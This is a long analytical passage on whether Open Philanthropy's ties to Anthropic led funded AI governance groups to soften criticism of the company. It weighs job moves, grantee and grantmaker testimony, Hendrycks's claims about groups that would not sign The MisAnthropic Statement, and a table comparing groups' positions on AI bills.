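There were also many ties to OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and the two companies later shared a board member. Moskovitz still fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to the *New York Times* article that Matrice Jacobine quotes. A grant, a board seat and a business relationship did not guarantee lasting goodwill towards OpenAI, and similar ties may not guarantee it towards Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Karnofsky's family tie to OpenAI ended when the Amodeis left, while his tie to Anthropic continues.

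| Person | Role at the funder or a governance group | Tie to an AI company | What the funder's policy could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 | OpenAI director, 2017–21; husband of Anthropic's president; Anthropic employee since 2025 | Keep him out of particular decisions |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Handles AI policy grants | Anthropic director in 2023 | Make him withdraw from grants or leave the board |
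| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor | Early investor in Anthropic and former board observer | Little, since the published rules are for staff |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | Anthropic trustee from September 2023, since departed | Nothing, since he worked for a grantee |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher at Open Philanthropy until late 2025 | Anthropic employee | Nothing after he left |

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

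Carlsmith, unusually, published a long explanation of why he changed jobs. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI grants, such as how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He thought his background in philosophy suited him to this work, and he wanted to see first-hand the kind of AI development he had been writing about.

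He then went through the objections. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would like to be. He didn't consider that question decisive, because he thought a person could do useful work inside a harmful institution. Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on restraining AI development from outside. He replied that restraint was extremely important, but that somebody also had to learn how to make the systems safe. He agreed that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, and that this might make people less willing to criticize it. He had no real answer to this and said he was mostly "biting the bullet".

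Carlsmith's post strongly criticizes his new employer. He put the chance of catastrophe in double digits and thought Anthropic might play a part in it. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of these companies try. He supported international restraint and thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally. He was also wary of any argument for the company that relied on it doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

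Elmore replied "Sellout" on Twitter and called the post "grade A cope". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same complaint, saying that the post read as a complete justification for not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another thought Carlsmith judged the objections to be weaker than his replies. Carlsmith's text supports the second reading better, since he answers most of the objections and says where his answers fall short. But Elmore's complaint is partly about conduct. She would expect someone who believes that no company should be allowed to do this work to spend his time stopping it.

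He negotiated what he would be free to say. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He also keeps its communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI, and he showed them the post before he published it. He acknowledged that informal social pressure might restrain him too. He said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted.

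Carlsmith planned to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably even if his shares lost their value. A commenter on his post asked why he was taking shares at all. The commenter argued that his job might lead him to conclude that Anthropic should stop training or releasing a model, and that a basic precaution would be to make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Refusing the shares would not be extreme by the standards of auditing, where accountants may not own shares in the companies they audit.

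Carlsmith published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so his earlier and later writing can usefully be compared. If his later writing became noticeably kinder to Anthropic or less supportive of international restraint, that would be evidence that the job had changed his views. It would be weaker evidence about governance groups, because he was a researcher at the funder and did not decide which groups got money.

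The wider complaint is that such moves have made the effective altruism movement unfit to oppose AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to these companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Carlsmith would agree about the concentration of talent, but his own post makes him a poor example of someone willing to hand over the future.

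### Horizon fellows in Congress

People also move from the funder's network into government. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen of the Horizon Institute's AI fellows. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Three senators leading the Senate's AI work under Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

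Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. He said Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic meant the AI industry was in effect placing its own staff in Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

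Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing them. Other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows, which federal law permits. Zwetsloot hoped that Congress would one day have enough experts of its own not to need such programmes.

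Congress lacks AI experts. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) found that as late as October 2026 no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. An office without an expert will probably accept one it doesn't have to pay, and that person may then have considerable influence.

Politico found a weakness in the claim about selection. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's own page later left out the passage about shared interests. People with that interest will probably give catastrophic risks more attention than the average congressional aide does, though the interest is not itself a policy position. Zwetsloot did not answer when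 Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Stretton's objection is about who pays the fellows, so it holds even if every fellow behaved perfectly. But he goes too far in describing them as industry staff. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, and its own main donor had invested in Anthropic, but neither company paid or supervised the fellows. The offices said their own senior staff supervised them. At least two fellows had little to do with AI bills. The one in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on a law about computer chips.

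The critics in the article also feared nearly the opposite of what pause campaigners fear. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the fellows and think tanks would distract from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and would lead Congress to a licensing system that only the largest companies could cope with. Pause campaigners would mostly welcome more attention to extinction and a government that could refuse licences. As of 2023, the network's critics in Washington had not noticed any softness towards AI companies of the kind Elmore describes.

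Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that supporters of faster AI development used these connections to argue that allies of Anthropic were influencing Democratic staff. Two of the three senators working with Schumer on AI, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, are Republicans. Tani also reported that coverage of these connections had bothered Open Philanthropy, which hired more staff with political communications experience.

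### What a count of job moves would need

Politico and the pause campaigners deliberately chose striking cases. Those cases can't show whether people move from governance groups to AI companies more often than one would expect, or whether their views change when they move.

The first is a complete list of everyone who worked at the groups on a given date, including those who later went to universities, stayed or left the field. Archived staff pages and professional profiles would supply most of it. Suppose ten groups employed 200 people at the start of 2023, and 24 of them, or 12 percent, had joined an AI company within three years.

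That percentage means little without a base rate. AI companies have been hiring very quickly, so they would also have hired people with similar skills who never worked for a group funded by Open Philanthropy. If 10 percent of comparable technology-policy researchers joined AI companies, the groups' excess is 2 percentage points, or about four people. Similarly, if 15 of the 24 (63 percent) went to Anthropic, that figure has to be compared with Anthropic's share of all the policy and safety jobs on offer before it can be read as favouritism.

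The last requirement is a record of people's views before and after they changed jobs. Readers who didn't know the writers' names could score their published work from 0 (no restrictions on AI) to 10 (a complete halt). The table shows invented scores for people who changed jobs and colleagues who stayed.

| | Two years before the move | Last year before the move | Year after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
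| People who joined a company | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Colleagues who stayed | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

The movers' average score fell by two points and their colleagues' fell by one, perhaps because opinion was shifting across the field. That leaves a one-point difference for the move to explain, but half of it appeared before anyone changed jobs. The scores alone can't show whether hope of a job caused that early softening, so a study would also need the date when each person first talked to the company about a job.

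Any such study would have gaps, because many people publish less once they join a company, and those who remain free to write may be the ones who agree with the company. Carlsmith's case is useful because his arrangement leaves him free to write about most things, but few employees have published the terms they work under.

### People who leave the companies

Staff also move in the other direction. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew much attention in September 2026, had previously trained models at OpenAI. He left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. Giving up that money makes his alarm more believable, and it shows that the prospect of Anthropic shares doesn't keep everyone quiet.

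Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, says Coxon belonged to the network of people worried about AI before he took either of his two jobs at AI companies, and that the network helped to stage his departure. This contradicts the usual story, in which a programmer took a fresh look at his work, became alarmed and quit. Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, is scornful of such fears but grants that Coxon's seem heartfelt. If his account is right, Coxon is a weaker witness to what the work revealed, but he is also a counterexample to the theory that working at an AI company makes people less worried, since he would have stayed worried through both jobs.

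While Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements in force, the silence of former employees was poor evidence that they had nothing to complain about. Carlsmith thought the agreements were bad. The company has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

Departures like Coxon's can also make the people who remain look more captured than they are. If 50 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it should stop training stronger models, and 20 of those 50 resign, the share who hold that view drops from 50 percent to 38 percent (30 of 80). A journalist who surveyed the staff before and after might conclude that the company had pressured some of them into dropping their opposition, although nobody had changed their mind. The 30 who remain may later change their minds, since they have fewer allies and hear the case for stopping less often, but that would be a separate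 effect.

The same process can hide a problem at a governance group. Suppose a think tank has 20 researchers, and the five who most admire Anthropic leave to work there. The remaining staff will be more critical of the company on average, so the think tank will look more independent even though Anthropic has just hired a quarter of its researchers.

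## First-hand accounts from applicants, grantees and grantmakers

Applicants and grantmakers can describe conversations that don't appear in tax returns or on staff pages. They know what they said and heard, but they usually have to guess the other side's reasons. Almost everyone who has spoken publicly about Open Philanthropy's AI grants also had a stake in them, because they wanted its money, had lost it or helped to give it away.

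### Elmore's conversations in 2023

Elmore says that pursuing a pause forced her to quit her job at Rethink Priorities. She also says that Open Philanthropy's staff gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 and "tried to make me feel like I was stupid" so that she would drop the idea.

She took part in these conversations, so her report that the staff discouraged her is credible unless somebody contradicts it. Her description doesn't make clear whether they rejected a grant application or refused to look into the policy at all. She also doesn't repeat their reasons or name the person who gave them, so her claim that the reasons were lies is hard to assess. A bad argument is a lie only if the person making it doesn't believe it, and in 2023 a grantmaker could sincerely have doubted that the public would support a pause or that a new protest group could win one.

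Elmore mistook an ally for an opponent in an exchange under the same post. A commenter complained that her tone was driving away potential sympathizers, and she answered that he was threatening not to care about a problem in the world because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone who knew him then pointed out that he had made large personal sacrifices to work on AI and had worked with a member of her own team on a project that argued for grassroots outreach to Congress. She could still be right about Open Philanthropy, but her confidence about its motives adds little to the evidence.

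Her complaint about how people judge her results is stronger. She wrote that effective altruists would not come to her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the whole approach. A funder can make the same mistake by refusing money to a new kind of group and later treating its small size as proof that it doesn't work.

The 2024 donation election offers a rough comparison because ordinary forum users decided it, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff. Elmore spent a lot of time answering questions she called very demanding. PauseAI US ranked well but narrowly missed a share of the money, though some people who had read the discussion donated to it separately. So voters with no grants to protect were fairly sympathetic to the group, but enough of them preferred other charities to keep it from winning a share.

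Open Philanthropy does not appear to have answered Elmore's account publicly, and its staff have said little about PauseAI by name. Muehlhauser came closest to a reply in late 2024, when he explained what his colleagues preferred to fund. He said they were very unsure how large the risks from AI were, which were worst, when they might arrive and what would help, so they had put most of the money into training people and basic research, and less into campaigns for specific measures.

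That policy counted against a pause campaign, but it had exceptions. Muehlhauser also said that groups with Open Philanthropy's support regularly advocated rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose. Elmore could fairly ask why a pause was not among the exceptions, and Muehlhauser's general explanation doesn't cover that.

### The Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which sought binding rules for AI developers and closed after it lost its funding. He had as much reason as Elmore to resent the funders, but he mainly blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds and methods in the last post of his forum series on AI governance.

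Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had already produced a dozen good ideas, but hardly anyone was turning them into bills or pressing Congress to pass them. He traced the imbalance to the grantmaking teams, which by his count had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He thought the academic thinkers would see the merits of a research proposal more easily, and that they might also be friendly with the researchers who applied, which could subtly bias their decisions.

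Green-Lowe then searched professional profiles for the previous jobs of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and four other funders, including Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. One person had spent a decade as a mainstream charity's chief development officer, which he took to be mostly a fundraising job. Three had led teams or done front-line work at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held other charity jobs.

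Green-Lowe's census is good evidence that these teams recruit from a small pool of people, though profiles can omit jobs. It is weaker evidence about why his center lost its funding, because he did not compare the decisions of grantmakers with and without political experience. The census also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported PauseAI US, so a narrow background does not always lead a funder to reject campaigners.

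Green-Lowe had seen more directly how applicants learn what a funder wants. He had worked for five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Every applicant could see the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the number of apartments it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the organizers published the results.

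At the Center for AI Policy he had nothing comparable. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought the center should have edited for $2 million, how much press coverage it should have earned and how often its staff should have met congressional officials. He didn't know the answers when he began hiring, and still didn't when he wrote the post. He said that if he had known what his donors expected in 2023, he might have told them he couldn't do it on that budget. In his view, funders had distributed hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety on "no basis that grantees are allowed to see".

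Green-Lowe argues that written criteria would make favouritism harder. A grantmaker who wanted to reject a strong applicant would have to give it a false score or explain the exception, and he thinks most people who work for charities would find an outright lie distasteful. He supported the point with something Muehlhauser wrote in 2011, years before handling grants, about how rarely people use the slow, effortful parts of the mind that reason carefully. An informal process would let friendships at Anthropic or a liking for academic papers influence a grantmaker's decision without the grantmaker noticing.

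But homelessness services are much easier to score than AI policy. Green-Lowe himself says that funders get almost no feedback about which governance projects reduce the risk of catastrophe. A rubric that gave points for meetings with officials might reward a group for holding useless meetings. He answers that funders should choose the best available measures and depart from the score when they can explain why. That seems reasonable, but it would leave funders much of their present discretion.

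A week before he published, Green-Lowe sent the post to all five funders so that they could correct factual errors. Several people offered corrections, which he called helpful, but he judged that none changed his main point. Muehlhauser's description of Open Philanthropy's priorities supports Green-Lowe's claim that research and training got more money than advocacy. The two men disagree about whether that was wise, but neither relies on Anthropic to explain it.

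### The areas Good Ventures left in 2024

In 2024 the donors explained some of their refusals. Berger announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures was leaving some areas and did not plan to enter new ones in the near term. The areas it left had received less than 5 percent of its giving, which would be under $30 million a year based on Habryka's estimate of the total. Berger also wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially in Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophes, which includes AI.

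His announcement did not list the areas, so readers pieced a list together in the comments. They named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, the moral status of digital minds, and gene editing. Habryka's list added right-leaning politics and support for the rationality community, the movement around LessWrong. Nobody named criticism of AI companies, but Habryka guessed elsewhere that most efforts to explain AI to a broad public could get money only if they agreed closely with Open Philanthropy's goals, which would hurt a campaign to pause AI development.

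Moskovitz joined the discussion. (His name no longer appears on his comments, but people who replied to him used it.) He said that controversial grants used up his attention, energy and political influence as well as his money. Many people in San Francisco reviled him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. His only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. He concluded that the public would hold him responsible for whatever his grantees did, however many intermediaries stood between them.

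Moskovitz would not explain particular decisions. He said people in effective altruism would use each extra detail to attack him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". This is understandable, since he was spending hours answering critics online, but it leaves grantees to guess what might embarrass him. A think tank director could reasonably wonder whether a report calling for Anthropic to stop training new models would embarrass Moskovitz, even if he would have welcomed it.

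Habryka told Moskovitz how his decisions had affected people at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz replied that, going by Habryka's understanding of how the staff felt, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it. Donors rarely concede so much in public, but Moskovitz did not work in Open Philanthropy's office and said he trusted Habryka's reading of the staff more than his own. He was therefore accepting Habryka's account, not independently confirming it. They were also discussing the abandoned areas, and neither mentioned a grantee who had held back criticism of Anthropic.

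Another commenter, writing anonymously, was fairly sure that leaders had told Open Philanthropy's staff only that "we" no longer worked in these areas. If so, the staff would have had no reason to look for other donors. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was willing to continue the work with new donors and had invited them twice in the announcement. The commenter answered that former grantees had described something different. Both accounts could be accurate if some of the people who dealt with grantees did not know what the leaders intended.

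Some of these limits lasted little more than a year. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it now worked with more donors, but it might have seemed larger to a group that had abandoned a project in 2024 to keep its grant.

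### Habryka on limits that nobody states

Habryka thinks Open Philanthropy leaves its limits unstated because stating them would embarrass it. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that a group working in an area the funder had abandoned would usually lose all its funding, including money for unrelated projects. There might be exceptions if the unwelcome work was a very small part of what the group did. He named Lightcone and two programmes for gifted students, SPARC and ESPR, among the groups affected, and suggested that doubters ask the staff.

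Moskovitz largely confirmed his account. He said he had first tried to handle the problem case by case but could not predict which grants would lead to outcomes he disliked, so he decided a broader rule was necessary. Habryka called the rule a blacklist and agreed that Moskovitz's explanation reasonably described what had happened.

Habryka alleged that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser then wrote that his team considered such work urgent and regularly recommended it to "several funders". A reader noticed that this sentence did not mention Good Ventures and asked whether the omission meant anything. It did, and Muehlhauser admitted only then that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund such work. He called this reluctance fuzzy at the edges and far narrower than Habryka had claimed.

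Habryka had exaggerated a real limit, and Muehlhauser's first statement would have led many readers to think there was no limit. Muehlhauser added that other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available for conservative AI policy work, and that Good Ventures itself funded plenty of work with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships. Even so, a conservative founder deciding whether to quit a job needed to know that the largest donor might refuse to fund them.

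Habryka is less reliable about who could get money. In 2024 he listed many founders and early thinkers of AI safety who he thought could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy. The list included Carlsmith, whom Open Philanthropy employed at the time. Habryka later said he meant funding for the work each person considered most important, and he added some counterexamples to the post. His best guess was that Redwood Research would also fail to get funding, though he was quite uncertain. About a year later Redwood got its grant of more than $36 million from Coefficient. The donors had relaxed some of their limits by then, so his guess may have been right in 2024 but was soon out of date.

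He also reported his impression that FAR AI, a research group with Open Philanthropy funding, was unhappy with the funder. He believed Open Philanthropy had pressed FAR AI to spend less time on research the group thought important and more on bringing new people into the field. If FAR AI confirmed this, it would be a clear example of a funder influencing a group's choice of work. The alleged pressure fits Muehlhauser's statement that Open Philanthropy prioritized developing talent, and it doesn't involve being kind to Anthropic.

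Habryka gave no example of a group that lost money for criticizing AI companies. He had the impression that Open Philanthropy stopped minding attacks on OpenAI after Altman's firing, which would support the idea that friendship had kept grantees quiet. But the firing also gave people new reasons to criticize OpenAI, so grantees might have become harsher whatever their funder thought.

Another commenter in that discussion described a culture in which people around Open Philanthropy check with one another before saying or doing anything controversial. The commenter suspected that the Center for AI Safety would never have published its 2023 statement on extinction risk if its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been deeply involved in that circle. Yet the center was reportedly getting nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy around then. If both claims are correct, a group can take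 a lot of the funder's money without joining its social circle, and the circle may do more than the money to keep people quiet.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser wrote his general defence in late 2024, after encountering what he saw as a growing number of misconceptions. He said that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of the funding opportunities it saw. A refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", he wrote, and most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Staff often thought a project was good and important but better suited to another funder, or had other priorities that quarter. He added that a grant did not mean Open Philanthropy endorsed everything the recipient did.

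He is right about any single refusal. Many refusals together can reveal more if outsiders know what else the funder was considering. If Open Philanthropy rejected every group calling for a pause but funded equally inexperienced groups with other aims, outsiders could reasonably conclude that the call for a pause had counted against the applicants. They still wouldn't know whether the staff thought a pause was bad policy or wanted to spare Anthropic. Open Philanthropy could make this clearer by giving applicants fuller reasons, but that would take staff time and start arguments with some of them.

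On independence, Muehlhauser said his colleagues spent almost no time promoting particular policies and preferred to fund many people who would develop and debate ideas. He said these grantees often disagreed, and some advocated nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy, he said, had also funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on global catastrophes, including some who doubted that AI could cause one.

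That is a wide range of opinion, but it could still exclude the views that matter here, which are those that threaten Anthropic's business. A researcher who doubts that AI is dangerous poses no such threat. A grantee that kept its funding after demanding that Anthropic stop training new models would be a better example.

Muehlhauser wrote that the companies were creating enormous risks to humanity and that their safety and security precautions were inadequate. He called for substantial regulation, and he wanted people to criticize specific reckless behaviour and to celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He said that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, as did many senior people at grantees, but added, "I think this happens too infrequently." When readers doubted him, he posted the list of examples that Habryka then partly corrected.

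His complaint that grantees criticized too little counts against the theory that he wanted them to keep quiet, but it doesn't explain why they didn't criticize more. Some may have had nothing critical to say. Others may have feared the donors or Anthropic more than they feared him, or may not have believed him. He had been an Anthropic director only a year earlier, and his post criticized the leading companies as a group without singling out Anthropic. A grantee could have concluded that it was safe to criticize the industry but remained unsure about criticizing Anthropic specifically.

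He also said that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the donors his team advised. He hoped that several other funders of its size would eventually enter the field with different strategies. If he is right about the donors, a group that lost Good Ventures' support for being too controversial would have had trouble finding a bolder funder among the others his team advised.

### Hendrycks on groups that would not sign

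Hendrycks gave the most direct testimony about Anthropic. In November 2026, he said that many groups privately supported *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a declaration against the company that appeared the day before its shares began trading, but feared for their relationships or future funding. If his account is accurate, these groups were censoring themselves.

Hendrycks was in a good position to know. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that his center organized the statement, so he may have heard directly from people who declined. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) gives the center a smaller role, saying that it joined a coalition. Either way, Hendrycks had an interest in attributing the absent names to fear, because readers would think less of the statement if those people had disagreed with it.

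Hendrycks didn't name any groups, describe any threats, or say how many groups he meant by "numerous". No group appears to have publicly confirmed or denied his account. A frightened group would be unlikely to come forward, so their silence is weak evidence about whether he was right.

The fear of losing future funding may not be about Coefficient. Anthropic's founders and employees were about to have enormous sums to give away, and an organization hoping for some of that money had a reason to keep its name off the list. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz publicly urged Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, which suggests he might have tolerated a signature better than some grantees expected. "Relationships" could mean friendships, but it could also mean working ties, since an organization that tests Anthropic's models before release needs the company's cooperation.

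People also decline to sign statements for ordinary reasons. The forum post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes another declaration, which its organizers circulated mostly among safety researchers outside the leading companies. Some agreed with the declaration but still would not sign. The post discusses their objections and whether to call for a "ban", which can sound permanent, or a "pause", which can sound short. Similarly, a group might think Anthropic unsafe but object to the accusation that the company is trying to amass power.

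Hendrycks reported a specific reason and was not simply inferring fear from a missing signature. A journalist could check his account without exposing anyone by interviewing the groups in confidence, then publishing how many confirmed it and whose reaction they feared. The journalist could also ask whether any of them had seen another group lose a grant or a relationship after criticizing Anthropic.

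### Motives on both sides

Rejected applicants have good reason to prefer conflict of interest as an explanation, because it is easier to accept than a weak proposal and makes a better appeal to other donors. Some bitter accounts would exist even if Open Philanthropy were perfectly fair. If it rejected 90 percent of applicants regardless of their views, and 20 pause groups applied, it would reject about 18 of them. If a third of those complained publicly, readers would find about six similar accounts of unfair treatment.

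Funders have equally good reason to prefer an explanation that blames the proposal or the budget. A programme officer could lose their job for admitting that a friendship had influenced a grant, and could embarrass the main donor by admitting that the donor disliked a project. A grantmaker may also give a false reason out of kindness, such as telling a weak applicant that the project would suit another funder better. So even if Elmore proved that the staff had misled her in 2023, she would still have to show that they did it for Anthropic.

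Current grantees would know most about any pressure, but they also have the most to lose by describing it, so their silence is hard to interpret. This also gives extra weight to statements that weaken the speaker's own case, such as Moskovitz's concession about a chilling effect or Habryka's admission that Open Philanthropy had become more relaxed about criticism.

Documents written at the time would be better evidence than anyone's memory. Elmore and Green-Lowe could publish whatever Open Philanthropy wrote to them when it turned them down. With their consent, Coefficient could release its staff's notes on both decisions, including any conflicts of interest that the investigators disclosed.

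## Public positions of funded and unfunded groups compared

Endorsements, signatures and testimony are public and dated, so outsiders can compare them without relying on anyone's memory of a conversation. Many of these comparisons are useless for testing the capture accusation, though, because Anthropic and its critics often want the same law.

### Decisions that can test a group's independence

California's SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, is a poor test of capture. Anthropic endorsed it and the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored it, so a captured group and an independent one would both have had reason to support it. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress debated in 2025 has the same problem, since Amodei and the pause campaigners all opposed it.

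New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, is a slightly better test of Anthropic's influence. When the state legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company had no official position but complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Still, a group that made the same complaint may have been following Anthropic or may have reached the same view independently.

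SB 1047 is more useful for this comparison because Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken it. The superintelligence statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 is also more useful. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would stop Anthropic from building the systems it is working towards, though it would stop its rivals too.

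The table compares ten groups on four decisions. A dash means that the group's stance is not established.

| Group | Main funder | SB 1047 (2024) | Ban on state AI laws (2025) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | MisAnthropic Statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic* | Investors and customers | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave lukewarm support | Opposed | Did not sign | Its target |
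| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy (nearly half of revenue in 2022–23) | Co-sponsored | – | – | Led it |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Open Philanthropy, its founding funder | Founder supported | – | Founder signed | Executive director signed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Open Philanthropy until about 2022, then private donors | – | – | – | President signed |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Open Philanthropy | No institutional position | No institutional position | No institutional position | Nobody named |
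| Centre for the Governance of AI | Open Philanthropy and others | No institutional position | No institutional position | No institutional position | Nobody named |
| Horizon Institute | Open Philanthropy in its early years | No institutional position | No institutional position | No institutional position | Nobody named |
| Future of Life Institute | A 2021 cryptocurrency gift | Supported | Opposed | Organized it | Three people signed |
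| PauseAI and PauseAI US | Future of Life Institute; Survival and Flourishing Fund and others | Supported | Opposed | – | Leaders of both signed |
| Encode | Not established | Co-sponsored | Opposed | – | Nobody named |
| AI Now Institute | Not established | – | Opposed | – | Nobody named |

Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the first six groups listed below Anthropic. Three of those six have a named signatory on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as do two of the other four. The accusation doesn't predict equal shares, but ten hand-picked groups are far too few to establish a rate.

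A group's type of work is a better predictor of whether it signed than its funding. Five of the ten groups mainly campaign or combine campaigning with research: the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the PauseAI groups and Encode. Four of these signed. Of the five that mainly do research or train people, only the Center for Human-Compatible AI signed.

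Open Philanthropy's money could still explain that difference. US tax law penalizes a private foundation such as Good Ventures if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, and think tanks often avoid endorsing bills so that officials in both parties will keep listening to them. Pause campaigners can reasonably object to how quiet the field is about legislation, but a foundation that chooses mainly to fund research would have quiet grantees even if Anthropic did not exist.

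Two groups in the table did have something to lose. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 in February 2024. Open Philanthropy had reportedly supplied much of the center's revenue over the previous two years. Anthropic spent that summer trying to soften the bill. If Open Philanthropy was using its grants to protect Anthropic, they did not stop the center's lobbying arm from backing the bill.

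The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The center received about $11 million more in 2021, spread over five years. During that second grant, Russell urged California's governor to sign SB 1047 and then signed the superintelligence statement. However, he has tenure and the money was already committed, so he had less reason to be careful than a think tank director waiting for next year's renewal would have had.

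### A group that Anthropic pays directly

Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a campaign nonprofit, and that Amodei and Anthropic researchers gave to its political committees. The nonprofit and its committees want binding rules for the most advanced AI developers and back candidates from both parties.

One of the candidates it supported in November 2026 was Scott Wiener, who won a seat in Congress. As a state senator, Wiener wrote SB 1047, which Anthropic had worked to weaken, and Anthropic's money then helped elect him. This is some evidence against the theory that the company's money always goes to people who will go easy on it, although Wiener also wrote SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

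Public First Action's positions can't show whether Anthropic's money changes minds, because Anthropic presumably chose the group for views it already held. The group's demands are also close to Anthropic's own. A disagreement between the two over a particular bill would be a better test.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by late November 2026 Anthropic was losing allies who had helped build it. Some of them had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading.

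In the first of the text's three sentences, the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. In the second, they say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. In the third, which begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", they urge readers to reject its attempt to amass power. According to a short preface, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but the text singles out Anthropic because no other developer presents itself as a safety company.

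Constantin summarizes the Center for AI Safety's three reasons for the accusation: Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but advertises it to investors as a core advantage, it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The case of SB 1047 supports the last charge, though Anthropic would answer that it was improving the bill.

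The center's announcement described the center as one member of a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it led the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website are also at the center's domain. The center's leading role matters because Hendrycks, who runs it, became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023 for a token salary. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, is among the first five signatories. The charges may still be correct, but readers of a statement against one AI company should know that the organizer has advised a competitor, and the website lists only Hendrycks's post at the center.

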